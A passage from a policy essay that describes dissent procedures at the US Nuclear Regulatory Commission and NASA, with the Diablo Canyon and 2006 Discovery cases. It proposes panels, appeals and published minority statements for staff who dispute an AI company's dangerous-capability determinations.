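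Once the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has taken a position, an employee who disagrees can file a differing professional opinion. She describes the position, explains why she thinks it is wrong, and sets out what could happen if the agency does not change it. If the opinion qualifies, the head of the relevant office or region appoints a panel of three people, one of whom she chooses. The panel examines the evidence and writes a report with recommendations. The head of the office then decides and explains the decision to her in writing. She can appeal to the agency's Executive Director for Operations, or to the commissioners if her office reports directly to them. The NRC publishes a summary of the outcome and, if she wishes, can also publish the case file with sensitive information removed.

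Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this process in 2013. He argued that, given new findings about nearby faults, the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it met the earthquake requirements in its licence. The NRC rejected his opinion and, in September 2014, his appeal, but it explained its reasons, and outsiders could read both sides. The dispute was partly about which earthquake standard the licence required, much as people can accept the same test results and disagree about the wording of a threshold.

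Some dissenters are partly right, and reviewers can take many years to establish that. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, began objecting in the early 1990s to rules that let plants keep running with cracked tubes in their steam generators. A group from the agency's advisory committee of experts did not report on his objections until 2001. It saw no need for immediate action but found that several of his points deserved investigation.

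The procedure has not removed the fear of retaliation. Renee Pedersen, who managed the NRC's programmes for differing views, studied the problem in 2018 and reported that some employees believed speaking up had harmed them, which discouraged their colleagues from doing the same. NRC staff file only a few differing opinions a year. This could be because they settle most disagreements earlier, or because they think filing one would hurt their careers.

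### Formal dissent at NASA

NASA's rules for spaceflight projects send formal dissents to higher management rather than to a panel. A person who disagrees with a decision can either support it anyway or request a formal dissent if she thinks the matter is important enough for higher management to review. The two sides then write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their different positions and reasons, and what each recommends. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is also told of the dispute.

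The managers put their decision in writing, send it to the dissenter and add it to the project's records. If she is still not satisfied, she can appeal one level at a time, up to the head of NASA. When there is too little time for the paperwork, the two sides can present their arguments orally and write them up later.

The joint document is the best part of this process because the biologist and her manager would have to agree on what happened in the crop disease exercise before they argued about what it meant. They might find that they disagreed about only one thing, such as how many technical trade-offs a real weapons programme would involve.

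The 2006 launch of the space shuttle Discovery shows how recorded dissent can work. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed the launch because foam might break off the shuttle's fuel tank. Foam had fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia three years earlier. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections on the certificate for the flight but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, although that does not prove the risk was acceptable.

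Scolese and O'Connor were senior officials, and junior staff may feel less secure. Hundreds of current and former NASA employees signed the Voyager Declaration, a 2025 protest against budget cuts and weaker safety oversight, but many withheld their names even though NASA's rules forbid retribution against dissenters.

### Whether an AI company could use these procedures

The NRC's process handles disagreements inside a regulator. If Peck had won, the plant's owner would have lost money, but the officials who ruled on his opinion would not have. At an AI company, the executives who ruled on the biologist's objection might own shares whose value depended on the release. NASA is a closer comparison, because it builds what it launches and has deadlines to meet. But NASA sends disputes up the chain of command, which works badly when the person at the top made the original decision, as is the case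 at Anthropic and OpenAI.

A company could deal with this by combining the NRC's three-person panel with NASA's joint document. The biologist and the company would each choose one panel member who had not worked on the determination. The third could come from an outside evaluator. For a dispute about biology, that might be SecureBio, which already evaluates models for Anthropic. The panel would reply to both sides in writing, and the biologist could appeal to the board, which neither company's published policy now allows.

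Secrecy is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a panel could draw its internal members from the many employees who have already read the unredacted risk report. It would not have to publish anything about how to make a weapon or train a better model. Finding an expert who was not involved may be harder. The NRC has thousands of employees, but a company might have only a handful who can judge a virology test, and they might all have worked on the exercise.

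Speed is a more serious difficulty. A process that takes several months is of little use for a model that the company plans to release on Monday and replace six weeks later. A company could instead give the panel, say, five working days and treat the threshold as crossed until the panel replied. Six dissents in a year, for example, would cost the company 30 working days if each delayed a release by the full five days. Many dissents would cause no delay, because the company already applies the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

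The fast procedure could cover only objections that would change a safeguard or a release, and a slower panel could hear the rest. Its rulings would still be useful. If the panel decided in March that 16 hours of planning is weak evidence of laboratory skill, staff could design a better exercise for the model they tested in June.

### A minority statement

A company could also publish the disagreement without appointing anyone to resolve it. It would attach a minority statement to its determination, giving the objection, the evidence for it and the company's reply. The NRC's record of a refusal to concur works much like this, as did the objections on Discovery's flight certificate.

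METR similarly published both of its reviews of Anthropic's February risk report. It advised readers to consult the original review so they could see what had been wrong with the report before Anthropic fixed it.

The biologist's statement might take half a page. It would include her reading of the crop disease exercise and her manager's reply, and she and her manager would each say what result in a longer trial would change their mind. Readers might not know who was right, but they would know that the decision was close and what to look for in the next system card.

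Company lawyers would probably dislike disclosing the doubt, because if the model later caused harm, a victim could use the statement to show that the company had been warned. But the objection may already be in internal comments, which a court could order the company to produce. Disclosure would also make it harder to accuse the company of misleading the public. Anthropic's "not yet" would have been much less open to criticism in August if the next sentence had acknowledged the company's private doubts.

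Staff might attach a statement to every determination, and readers might then stop paying attention. It would help to keep statements short and require them to identify the disputed evidence. Managers might also press a dissenter to soften her wording, so she should have the final say over her text, except for redactions. She should be able to leave her name off it, although her colleagues may guess who wrote it. If the company has to redact most of the statement, it could still publish how many assessors disagreed and about which threshold, which would reveal almost nothing to competitors.
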